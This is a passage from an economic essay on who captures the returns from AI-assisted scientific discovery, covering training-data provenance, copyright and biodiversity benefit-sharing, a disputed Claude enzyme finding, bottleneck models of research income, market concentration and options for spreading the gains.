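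Selling tools to drug companies while developing drugs also creates a conflict of interest. To get useful answers, a customer has to show the model its targets and failed experiments, which would help a competitor. Anthropic's terms make customers' content confidential and forbid training on it, but a drug company can't easily check how its supplier handles that content. If enough customers moved their most valuable projects to an AI company with no drugs of its own, the lost fees could exceed what an early treatment like Mithril's is likely to earn.

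## What is owed to those whose data and ideas the AI used

A drug company that gives an AI model data from its failed experiments has a contract to protect that data. Most others who contribute to an AI discovery have no such contract, including the scientists whose data trained the model, the countries whose plants and microbes supplied the genes, and researchers whose unpublished ideas may have influenced the result. Different laws cover each group, and they usually don't give it a share of the money.

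### From a public archive to AlphaFold

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict protein shapes, mainly using about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. Scientists deposit their results because journals and funders require it, and anyone can download them for free. The archive's managers estimate that redoing one structure would cost roughly $100,000, which puts the cost of redoing all 170,000 at about $17 billion. Taxpayers paid for much of the original work.

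In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions, which grew to more than 200 million structures within about a year. Companies may use them commercially if they credit the source. Insilico took the predicted structure of a protein linked to liver cancer, designed molecules to block it, made only seven of them, and found one that bound to the protein. If that work led to a drug, Insilico would owe no money to DeepMind or to the scientists who filled the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold.

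DeepMind kept more control over AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, which also predicts how a protein and a drug molecule fit together. Academics can use it for non-commercial research, but among companies, only DeepMind's sister firm Isomorphic Labs can use it to design drugs. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million upfront and could pay nearly $3 billion in total. The agreements cover all of Isomorphic's design work, so nobody can tell how much of the money is due to AlphaFold, let alone to the archive.

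The depositors have no claim on that money because the archive releases its data without conditions, under a public-domain dedication called CC0. They had few rights to give up anyway. US copyright doesn't cover facts, such as the position of an atom. European law gives the maker of a database a separate right against large-scale copying, but that right would belong to the archive, not to the laboratories that supplied the data. The public funders' rights under the Bayh-Dole Act cover inventions, not lists of atomic coordinates.

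The archive could have charged by contract. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which keeps a similar archive for small molecules, charges companies for its full database and spends the fees on running it. A royalty for depositors would be much harder to manage. If companies paid 1 percent of $1 billion in yearly revenue from models trained on the archive, depositors would receive $59 a year for each of the 170,000 structures. The paperwork could easily cost more, and a developer would have had to negotiate with thousands of laboratories before starting.

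Free data also made it harder for one company to keep the gains. Within seven months of AlphaFold 3's publication, Chai Discovery and a group at MIT had trained similar models on the same archive and released them. That competition is probably worth more to the public than a small royalty would have been. But the competition depends on the archive containing most of what a good model needs, and drug companies have many unpublished structures that they could use to train better models for themselves.

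A public archive could ask for shared results or models instead of money. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, requires researchers to return their results so that others can use them. A protein archive could require companies to share any model they train on its data. But it could apply that rule only to new deposits, since nobody can withdraw the structures that are already free.

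### What copyright protects in a scientific paper

Copyright protects the papers and textbooks that AI companies use for training, but only their wording. The US statute expressly excludes ideas, processes and discoveries. Copyright lets a chemist who publishes a new catalyst stop others from copying the paragraphs that describe it, but not from using the catalyst. If a model learns about the catalyst from the paper and later proposes a better one, the chemist has no copyright claim to the better one. The dispute is over whether the developer was allowed to copy the paper to train the model.

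In the United States, what AI developers owe the owners of copyrighted training material depends on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first appellate ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal search service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in court opinions. ROSS Intelligence used material derived from the headnotes to train a rival search tool. The court held that copyright covers the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair. ROSS's tool showed its users court opinions, not headnotes, so a developer can infringe copyright in training even if its product never displays the copied text.

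The ruling doesn't settle the matter for models such as GPT or Claude. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported that the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) adds that they distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

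In June 2025 two judges in California found that training generative models on books was fair use on the facts before them, though one warned that such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic won on training in one of those cases but still agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading copies from pirate libraries rather than for training on them.

The ROSS ruling could still affect science through a rule called merger. If an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright doesn't protect the wording, because that would amount to protecting the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this rule wrong. A headnote resembles the sentence in an abstract that states the result, and there are few ways to write "the compound melts at 62°C". If courts protected sentences like that, publishers could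 come close to charging for facts. A developer could avoid the problem by extracting only the number, but that would be laborious across millions of papers.

Even if AI companies had to pay for scientific text, many researchers would receive little, because they often transfer their copyright to the publisher. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its text for an initial fee of more than $10 million. Some of its authors complained that nobody had consulted them. In the European Union, research organisations may mine any paper they can lawfully read, and companies may too unless the publisher has opted out.

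### Genes from public databases

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN treaty, recognises each country's rights over its plants, animals and microbes. Nearly every country has joined, but the United States has not. Under a later protocol, a company that wants to collect a soil bacterium in another country may need that country's permission and an agreement on sharing any benefits. But once somebody has published the bacterium's DNA sequence, any company can usually download it without asking.

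The Cali Fund, which the treaty's members agreed to create at a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, tries to collect payment for that use. It asks companies that use sequence data to pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue, as The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) explains. The money is meant for nature protection, and at least half should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund seeks payments from drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies, and from AI services that work with sequence data.

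Payment to the Cali Fund, which has operated since February 2025, is voluntary. By October 20, 2026, the fund had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). At 0.1 percent of revenue, a single company with sales of $7.1 million would pay that much, and a company that small would almost certainly fall below the fund's size threshold.

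A drug company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit would be asked for either $50 million (0.1 percent of revenue) or $100 million (1 percent of profit). The two rates give the same amount when profit is 10 percent of revenue, so if companies can choose, those with higher margins will pay on revenue. An AI company that is losing money can choose profit and pay nothing.

Companies asked to pay voluntarily have a reason not to, since their rivals may pay nothing. The Straits Times reports that companies also want stronger rules and safeguards, and that few governments offer them any incentive to pay. Even after a company pays, a country could still ask for its own payment, because the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision for the October 2026 summit in Armenia, leaves national benefit-sharing laws in place.

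The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total revenue or only on revenue from products that use sequence data. A general AI company with $30 billion in revenue, 1 percent of it from such products, would pay $30 million under the first rule and $300,000 under the second. The draft decision kept the existing rates, proposed a working group and invited views on what counts as "direct and indirect use". A broad definition could cover any model trained on gene sequences, even when a customer uses it for something else.

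### An enzyme system that two groups found

Anthropic's search of sequence data led to a dispute about ideas. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that Claude had found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to the announcement, Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

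About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, chose 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). One system, in viruses that infect bacteria, had an enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats that resemble CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

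Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN in October, "It is essentially the same finding". In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), a Turkish news report, he said that both groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, and that Claude had access to some of his project files and Slack messages.

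Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and said he could not show that it had. He told The New York Times he was concerned that the team's information might have been used to train later models. But he told CNN it was more plausible that people and earlier science had guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to those transcripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply as it appeared in The New York Times. It also quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, who said, "Many of us know about these systems." Both statements can be true, since researchers often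 know about things that nobody has published.

The close match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying. The genes are in sequence databases, so two groups looking for unusual enzymes of the same type could easily find the same ones. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives some evidence that Claude could have found the system unaided. Session records show that the model read the DNA and identified the repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This doesn't rule out an influence from earlier training, and Anthropic holds both the records and the model. Still, nobody has published evidence that the Copenhagen data was in the model's training data.

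Mestre's other objection, about how much of the work people did, has better support. The scientists chose the type of enzyme. Bot Mutiny also notes that the technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

### What contracts, records and patents could settle

The confidentiality terms would show what Anthropic was allowed to do with the team's information. Its business contracts bar it from training on customers' data, but that ban doesn't cover personal accounts. In 2025, Anthropic began asking personal account holders for permission to train on their chats, so the type of account and its settings matter. If a company used information it had promised not to use, the researchers could sue for breach of contract. They might also have a trade secret claim if they had kept the work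 confidential.

In either case they would have to prove that the company used their information and didn't find the system independently. The best evidence would be the company's training and access records, which a court could order it to hand over. Outsiders could run a cruder test by asking an older version of the model, without web access, what "jumbotrons" are. If it linked the nickname to these enzymes, and the team had never used the name in public, the most likely explanation would be that it was trained on private material. A wrong answer would prove little, since a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it.

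Mestre wants AI companies to get explicit consent, publish clear rules on how long they keep data, and separate the data a model uses to answer a question from training data. He also wants researchers to be able to check which connected files an agent can open. An access log that customers could inspect would help most in a dispute like this one, because neither side would have to rely on the company's word.

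Dated drafts, notebooks and chats could show that the Copenhagen team knew about the repeats before Anthropic did. That would strengthen the team's claim to scientific credit, but it wouldn't prove copying or give the team ownership. A US patent would still generally go to the first to file. Someone who believes an earlier applicant took their invention can challenge the application, but they must file their own and show that the idea reached the applicant. The chats would show that the idea reached Claude, but no court has decided whether that counts as telling the people at Anthropic.

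An early patent application would have helped less than it might seem. The unmodified genes are unpatentable in the United States, and in 2005 the Federal Circuit rejected claims to gene fragments with no specific known use. A provisional US application costs a few hundred dollars and holds a filing date for a year, but it can't make up for not knowing what the system does.

If there is ever a valuable patent, it would probably cover an altered version of the system that does something useful, such as editing human genes. Either group, or anyone else who has read Anthropic's report, could still invent that. The Copenhagen team's four years of work may give it a head start, but would not entitle the team to a share of a patent on someone else's independent invention.

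## Which scarce resources earn the returns, and who owns them

If somebody finds a use for the new enzyme system, much of the money will probably go to a firm with the laboratories, trial sites and sales staff to turn it into a treatment. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning what a firm needs besides a discovery to make a product from it. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that when a discovery is easy to imitate, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, while the innovator earns little.

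The asset has to be scarce as well as necessary. Suppose anybody can copy the design of a new pump. If a hundred factories can make it, they compete until they earn only a normal return, and customers get most of the gain. If only one factory has the right tools, its owner can ask for nearly all the profit without having invented anything. According to *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, innovators who lose out to imitators have often failed to build or find the manufacturing capacity they needed.

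Whether a pioneer profits from its innovation depends on how hard the innovation is to copy and who controls the other things it needs. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) gives examples of later entrants that overtook pioneers. Merck pioneered cholesterol-lowering drugs, but Pfizer entered late and did better with Lipitor, and Apple's iPod came after other digital music players. Teece also names pioneers that kept their lead for decades, such as Genentech and Intel.

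Teece classes AI as an "enabling technology", meaning it keeps improving and helps firms in many industries innovate. The pioneers of such technologies usually capture a tiny fraction of their value, because most of the uses are in other companies' businesses. The laser, for example, had no obvious application when it appeared around 1960. AI may be different, because a company that rents one model to every industry can charge for uses it didn't foresee. But it can't charge much if a rival rents out a similar model.

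### How a bottleneck collects the money

Jones's model of tasks, productivity and bottlenecks is about how fast research goes, but it also shows where the research budget ends up. A simplified version, meant only as an illustration, is:

R = 1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

Suppose a research project costs $100, of which $80 pays for tasks done by AI and $20 for laboratory work. If AI becomes ten times as productive, its tasks cost $8 and the laboratory work still costs $20. The project now costs $28, so the same budget buys about 3.6 times as much research. However productive AI becomes, the project can't cost less than $20, so the same budget can't buy more than five times as much research as it did at the start.

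| Share of tasks AI does | AI's productivity | Cost of a project | Research per dollar | AI's share of the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | $100 | 1 | 80% |
| 80% | 10 | $28 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 80% | 100 | $20.80 | 4.8 | 4% |
| 95% | 10 | $14.50 | 6.9 | 66% |
| 100% | 10 | $10 | 10 | 100% |

The table assumes that AI companies compete, so their prices fall in line with their costs. In the second row, AI does the same tasks as before far better, but its share of the income drops from 80 to 29 percent. The owners of the laboratory receive the other 71 percent. AI companies would still earn more in total if research budgets grew to more than 2.8 times their original size, which is possible because each dollar now buys much more research.

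Laboratories can receive a large share of the income without earning rent. If new laboratories can open at the old cost, the 71 percent pays for 3.6 times as many hours of laboratory work, and nobody earns an unusual return. If laboratories can't expand, there is still only enough capacity for one project. If the customer will pay $100 for that project and the AI costs $8, the laboratory can charge up to $92 for work that used to cost $20, and the extra $72 is rent.

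The illustration is also harsher than Jones thinks typical, because it requires every task in fixed proportions. Jones lets researchers make up for a slow step, to some degree, by doing more of the others. In that version AI's share of the income is:

s·a^(−b) / (s·a^(−b) + 1 − s)

The number b measures the strength of the bottlenecks. At b = 1 the proportions are fixed and AI's share of the income is 29 percent, as in the table. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields that imply a b of about ½ for the median field. The same tenfold improvement would then multiply output by 4.9, with a ceiling of 25, and leave AI with 56 percent of the income. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines.

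The number of tasks AI can do matters more, for both speed and income, than how well it does them. Machines, buildings and materials take about a third of research spending. From that share, Jones calculates that if every machine became infinitely productive at its present tasks, research in the median field would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI accounted for half of those non-labour tasks and only AI became infinitely productive, research would go 1.44 times as fast. But if infinitely productive machines also took over 90 percent of what human researchers do, research could be up to 225 times as fast. Jones points out that computers already take only a minute to do statistical calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match.

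The number of tasks AI can do varies both between fields and within them. Thinking is nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, while drug development and particle physics also need experiments. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds that AI's returns are strong for design tools such as AlphaFold and subtler for tools that generate questions. A single figure for AI's share of research would therefore leave out most of what matters to people who hope to earn returns from it.

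### If one company controls the AI

Suppose a single company owns the AI that is ten times as productive, and everyone else has only the old kind. The company spends $8 on work that would cost its customer $80 elsewhere, so it can charge just under $80 and keep almost $72. The project still costs about $100, AI's share of the income stays at 80 percent, and the customer gains almost nothing.

The leading company's profit depends on how far behind the second-best model is. If a rival sells an AI that is five times as productive as the old kind, the same work costs $16 with it, so the leader can charge no more than $16 and keeps $8. If the rival's AI is nine times as productive, the leader keeps 89 cents.

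If the laboratory is scarce too, its owner and the AI's owner have to negotiate how to split the $72. Either can stop the project by refusing to take part, and the formula doesn't determine their shares. A company that owned both would not have to negotiate, which is a reason for AI companies to buy laboratories and for drug companies to build their own models.

Once AI does every task, including the physical ones, the laboratory's income disappears. If AI companies compete, they get the whole $10, a tenth of what the project used to cost, and the customer keeps the other $90. If there is only one seller, it can charge up to $100 and keep $90. AI companies get all of the research income in both cases, so their share alone isn't enough to tell how rich their owners become.

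### Laboratories, trials and data

Contract laboratories already sell ordinary experiments to anyone who pays. Mithril, the one-employee company that Anthropic bought, used 11 of them. As long as there are many such laboratories and new ones can open, competition will keep their returns at a normal level. Owners of rare equipment and people with rare skills can earn more, at least until somebody builds more of the equipment or trains more people.

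Clinical trials are harder to expand. In the earlier example of a $100 million drug, AI cuts the cost of everything except the trials, which raises their share of the total from 80 to 98 percent. The scarcest input is often patients with the right disease, but they can't easily profit from being scarce, because ethics committees guard against payments large enough to sway people into taking risks. A hospital that can recruit these patients, or a drug company with good relations with many hospitals, is more likely to earn the returns.

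Somebody also has to vouch for the results. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies Teece's argument to AI and concludes that where general models can imitate each other's work, value moves to whoever holds the "accountability assets", the resources needed to check the work, sign it off and take responsibility for it. An adequate analysis that somebody will defend is worth more to a customer than a brilliant one without that backing. The paper illustrates its theory with worked examples but offers no measurements. The theory fits drug approval well, because a company has to submit evidence to a regulator and answer for it, but it fits mathematics poorly, because a computer can check a formal proof for almost nothing.

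Unpublished data may stay scarce too. In their study of the AI market, Korinek and Vipra expect private data to become more valuable as AI companies run short of good public text. They also note that companies can sometimes replace it with synthetic data, which is generated by a computer program. Synthetic data works well where a program can check the answer. It is less help to a chemist who needs to know which of a thousand molecules are toxic to rats, because someone has to test the molecules on rats to find out.

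Using AI at a bottleneck can eventually remove the bottleneck. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model by the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia in which every task generates data as a by-product. When one step holds up the rest, money and people move to it and pay there rises. But this work also produces the data AI needs to learn the task, and wages stagnate in the long run. A laboratory that let an AI company record each experiment would therefore be helping to make its own services less scarce. The model assumes that ordinary work yields usable data, which is doubtful. As Windfall Trust observes, start-ups now make a business of producing training data, and there would be no demand for it if everyday work supplied enough.

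### Chips and energy

Nvidia supplies the chips that most AI runs on, and it has far more market power than the AI companies that buy them. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found fierce competition among the makers of AI models and very little among their chip suppliers. They cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Several companies that manufacture the chips, or the machines used to make them, are also close to being monopolies.

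Teece's argument predicts this pattern. When models are close substitutes, their sellers pass most of the gains on to customers, while the maker of a chip that all the sellers need can charge each of them a high price. That price gives the chipmaker's biggest customers a strong reason to find another supplier. Google designs its own AI chips, and in 2024 Amazon and Microsoft were working on theirs. High profits also attract investment in new chip factories, though these are slow to build and depend on highly specialised methods.

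Electricity comes from many competing producers, so its price should stay closer to its cost. But a data centre needs a large supply in a particular place, and a new power line can take years. Until the line opens, the owner of a site that already has a connection can charge extra for it. That rent should last less time than a drug patent, but perhaps longer than an AI model stays ahead.

### Will one AI company pull ahead?

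Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each additional customer adds little to the cost. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took an estimated $130 million of computing, and spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. This favours big companies, which can spread the cost of training over more customers. One model can also serve many industries, so a firm that makes a good one for programmers has already done much of the work of making one for chemists.

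The number of companies that can survive depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of keeping up. Suppose AI companies together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year to keep up with the best. The market then has room for ten companies. If those earnings double while the cost of keeping up triples, it has room for six. Korinek and Vipra did not think anyone could tell whether the market or the cost would grow faster.

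At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, had 30 percent, and Google had 7 percent. OpenAI's lead shrank quickly. Within about a year, 16 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut its price by 92 percent in under 20 months. When users compared answers from OpenAI's best model with answers from the best model of Anthropic, the fourth-ranked company, they preferred OpenAI's only 57.7 percent of the time. Anthropic, which was too small in 2023 to be listed separately in the market-share figures, has since earned $16.3 billion in half a year.

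Korinek and Vipra describe several ways this competition could end. Social network companies also competed hard at first, until a few became dominant. AI lacks one of the main causes of that dominance, because one person's use of a chatbot doesn't make it much more useful to their friends. But customers do get used to a product, and their use generates data that can improve it.

A company's AI can also help build its next AI. If the company with the best model improves fastest, its lead grows with each version, and it could end up as the single seller in the example above. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra's evidence for this was that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code. The evidence is much stronger now that agents do much of the research at OpenAI, but Anthropic reports a steep rise too. If the leading companies all speed up together, none pulls ahead of the others, although all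 may pull ahead of a newcomer without such a model.

Large technology companies can also reduce competition by buying stakes in AI companies or hiring away their staff. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI, alongside a $650 million licensing deal. This removed an independent competitor without a formal acquisition.

### What free models do to the price

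An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, adapt and run. Meta began giving away its Llama models in 2023, partly because it makes its money from advertising and partly because the models were not then good enough to sell against the best. As Korinek and Vipra put it, competition had pushed the price all the way to zero. (Meta's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept the gift away from its main rivals.)

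A free model limits what companies can charge for better ones. If the free model is six months behind the best, customers will pay extra only for what the best model has gained in those six months. That may be worth nothing to a firm that wants its laboratory notes summarised, but a lot to a firm racing a rival to a new molecule. Research customers are therefore likely to be among the last to switch to free models, and a company might keep them even after losing its everyday customers.

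A free model still needs chips and electricity to run. In the example above, if the rival AI that is nine times as productive were open-weight, the customer would still pay $8.89 for computing. Open models reduce the income of companies that sell access to AI, but much of the remaining income goes to the owners of data centres, some of which are the same companies. The supply of free models also depends on somebody being willing to pay to train them. If a leading model cost $10 billion to train, few firms would give it away.

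### Patents on AI are a different matter

Figures on who owns "AI patents" don't show who owns AI's discoveries. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, identified 876,668 AI patents granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 in China from 2010 to 2023. A few large companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, dominate in the United States. Ownership in China is more mixed, and universities and state-owned companies play a larger part. Stock markets in both countries value AI patents above other patents.

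These patents cover AI itself, such as a method of recognising speech or a chip for machine learning. Insilico's patent on its lung drug covers a chemical, so it wouldn't count as an AI patent however much AI helped to find it. Discoveries made with AI would be hard to count in the same way, because patent applicants generally don't have to reveal how they found something.

Patents on AI could affect who makes discoveries if their owners used them to keep rivals from using the best research tools. There is little sign of that so far. IBM is one of the largest holders of AI patents, but it wasn't among the four leading model companies in Korinek and Vipra's ranking, and xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Money and chips seem to have mattered more than patents.

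### The bet on computing

The five largest US technology companies spent about $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked how much AI would have to earn to justify such spending. According to Windfall Trust's account, they estimate that the spending will reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19 percent of all private fixed investment in the United States. In their scenarios for 2030, the AI sector makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy.

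This is evidence of what the companies expect to earn, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter write that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion. The companies may also be overbuilding to keep up with each other, in which case the estimates are too high. Windfall Trust considers the lowest scenario the most useful because the higher ones add further productivity booms that may never happen.

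Much of the future income from data centres will repay what their owners invested. If $1.09 trillion of equipment lasted five years, its owners would need about $290 billion a year to get their money back with a 10 percent return. That is nearly nine times what Anthropic earns in a year at its recent pace, though not all of the equipment is for AI. Only income above that level would be rent, and the companies may not earn that much if they build too much.

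### Could computing end up with nearly everything?

So far, some step other than computing has always stayed scarce, but in *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a world in which none does. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AI systems will learn to do every kind of valuable work, each with a finite amount of computing, and that the world's supply of computing will grow without limit. These systems include ones that control robots, so the assumption covers laboratory work.

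Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, and supplementary if it can. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality are probably supplementary. People may keep much of the supplementary work. But a growing economy has to do more of every kind of bottleneck work, and since the number of people is limited, it eventually uses computing for all of them.

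From then on, a worker is worth at most the computing that they save. If it costs $50,000 a year to rent the computing that could do a chemist's job, the chemist earns no more than $50,000, even if the discoveries are worth millions. This puts a ceiling on the share of all income that goes to workers:

workers' share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Q is the economy's total computing power, and H is the computing power it would take to replicate everybody's work. As Q grows and H stays fixed, the ceiling on labor's share of income falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. In this model, total wages become a tiny part of a much larger economy, but they don't fall below their level before AI because people could always produce things among themselves in the old way.

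When computers do the science too, output grows faster than computing does:

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing grows by 20 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 percent a year. Scientists have no special claim to that extra growth, because their pay also can't exceed the cost of the computing that could replace them.

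Restrepo's figures suggest that the limit is some way off. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, and Restrepo puts one person's work at between 10^15 and 10^18. For 8 billion people, H is then at least 8,000 times as large as Q. If computing doubled every year, the ceiling on workers' share would take 13 years to fall to half at the low estimate, or 23 years at the high one. It could happen sooner if AI did people's jobs with less computing than a brain uses, as calculators already do with arithmetic.

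Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion* that the economy may run short of things that neither people nor computers can make, such as rare minerals, and that their owners would then take a share of the returns. They also object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing for granted. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware gave only a 45-fold increase. If a company keeps its algorithms secret, its shareholders could collect part of the income that Restrepo assigns to computing.

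Thompson and colleagues are also less confident about wages. Restrepo compares full automation with a world that has no AI, but workers today would be moving from partial to full automation and could lose from that. If shareholders of AI companies became rich enough, they might also gain the political power to change how the economy divides its income. Nobody could then count on being paid even the value of the computing their work saves.

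The larger problem for the ownership of discoveries is that the model leaves out patents, secret data and dominant chip companies, so it can't show whether their owners would profit. In the model, markets are perfectly competitive and every producer can use new knowledge for free. Nobody pays to build the computers, either. In reality, part of the income that goes to computing in the model would repay the builders of data centres, and the rent left over would depend on how hard the chip makers competed. Restrepo makes a good case that human scientists would lose their bargaining power if computing could replace all of them, but a weaker one that the money would go to the owners of computers rather than to the owners of something computers need.

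### Who owns the owners

Most of the companies that own the chips and data centres are listed on the stock market. Anyone with a pension or an index fund probably owns a little of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. Through them, savers also own part of the AI companies that are not yet listed. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon as investors in Anthropic. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

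Many American households own some shares, but a small minority own most of them. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1 percent of households own about half of all household-owned shares, the richest 10 percent own close to nine tenths, and the poorer half own about 1 percent. If AI research produced $100 billion a year of rent and all of it went to American households in those proportions, each household in the top 1 percent would get about $38,000 a year before tax, and each household in the poorer half would get $15. The Federal Reserve's figures leave out shares held by workplace pension funds, in which more people have a stake, so the true split is somewhat less extreme.

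Buying shares later won't do much to change this. When a company such as Anthropic lists its shares, their price already includes the profits investors expect. A teacher who buys at that price can expect an ordinary return for the risk, and earns more only if the company does better than investors expected. Most of the rent has already gone to the founders, employees and early investors.

Ownership across borders is just as uneven. Foreign investors hold a large minority of American shares, but they are mostly in other rich countries. Norway has 0.07 percent of the world's people, but its government has invested oil money abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians would gain from American AI companies without having a large one of their own. A country with few savings and no AI industry would benefit from new discoveries only as a customer. Those benefits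 could still be large, particularly from cheap medicines, but they would depend entirely on competition keeping prices down.

Shareholder data is a poor guide to who owns the other bottlenecks, because governments, universities and charities run many of the hospitals and laboratories that test new treatments. If trials turned out to be scarcer than chips, more of the income could go to public bodies than the figures on shareholders suggest. But public hospitals would have to charge drug companies more than a trial costs to run. Otherwise the companies would keep the value of access to scarce patients.

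## Ways to spread the returns more widely

Charging drug companies more for trials is one way for the public to get a share of the returns. A government can also own some of the computers and laboratories that research needs. It can shorten patents, buy them up or offer prizes. Or it can take part of the profits, which is what most of the ideas that politicians and AI companies put forward in 2025 and 2026 would do.

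### Public computers and laboratories

Taxpayers fund public computing, and researchers apply to use it. Since 2024 a US pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, has given academics computing time, data and AI models, some of them donated by companies. The Genesis Mission is building a much larger system around the national laboratories. Nobody owes the government a share of profits under either programme, so the returns spread only if researchers publish what they find or if the public system holds down private prices.

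A public model could limit what the leading company charges without being the best. In the earlier example of a $100 research project, suppose a government offered, at cost, a model half as productive as the leading company's. The most the company could charge would fall from nearly $80 to $16, and the project would cost $36. But if the public model fell behind and became only a fifth as productive as the company's, the price could rise to $40, so the government would have to keep paying for new versions. Private companies would also have less reason to train models if they expected to compete with a subsidised one.

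Cheap computing does little for researchers who can't get their ideas tested. Tomašev and colleagues expect physical testing to stay expensive without major investment in scientific infrastructure, and warn that automating idea generation would then only move the backlog to the laboratory. Public money might therefore spread more of the returns if it went into laboratories and trials.

In 2020 the British government funded RECOVERY, a trial of existing drugs on hospital patients with Covid. It showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid with no patent, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. No company had much reason to pay for that trial, because any manufacturer could sell the drug afterwards.

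Evidence from the human genome suggests that making results public encourages later research. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did, and sold the data under contracts that restricted its use. Once the public project had sequenced the same genes, anyone could use them. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2013) found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on the genes Celera had held than on other genes. Because Celera restricted use through contracts rather than patents, the result is relevant to AI discoveries that companies keep in private databases. It doesn't show whether a company would have done the original work without a way to charge for it.

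### Prizes and patent purchases

Shorter or narrower patents cost the government nothing. Patent holders give up some sales at high prices, and customers benefit from earlier competition. The theory of patent length implies that cheap discovery can justify a shorter term, but trade rules limit how much a country can shorten it. A company can also avoid the change by keeping its process secret.

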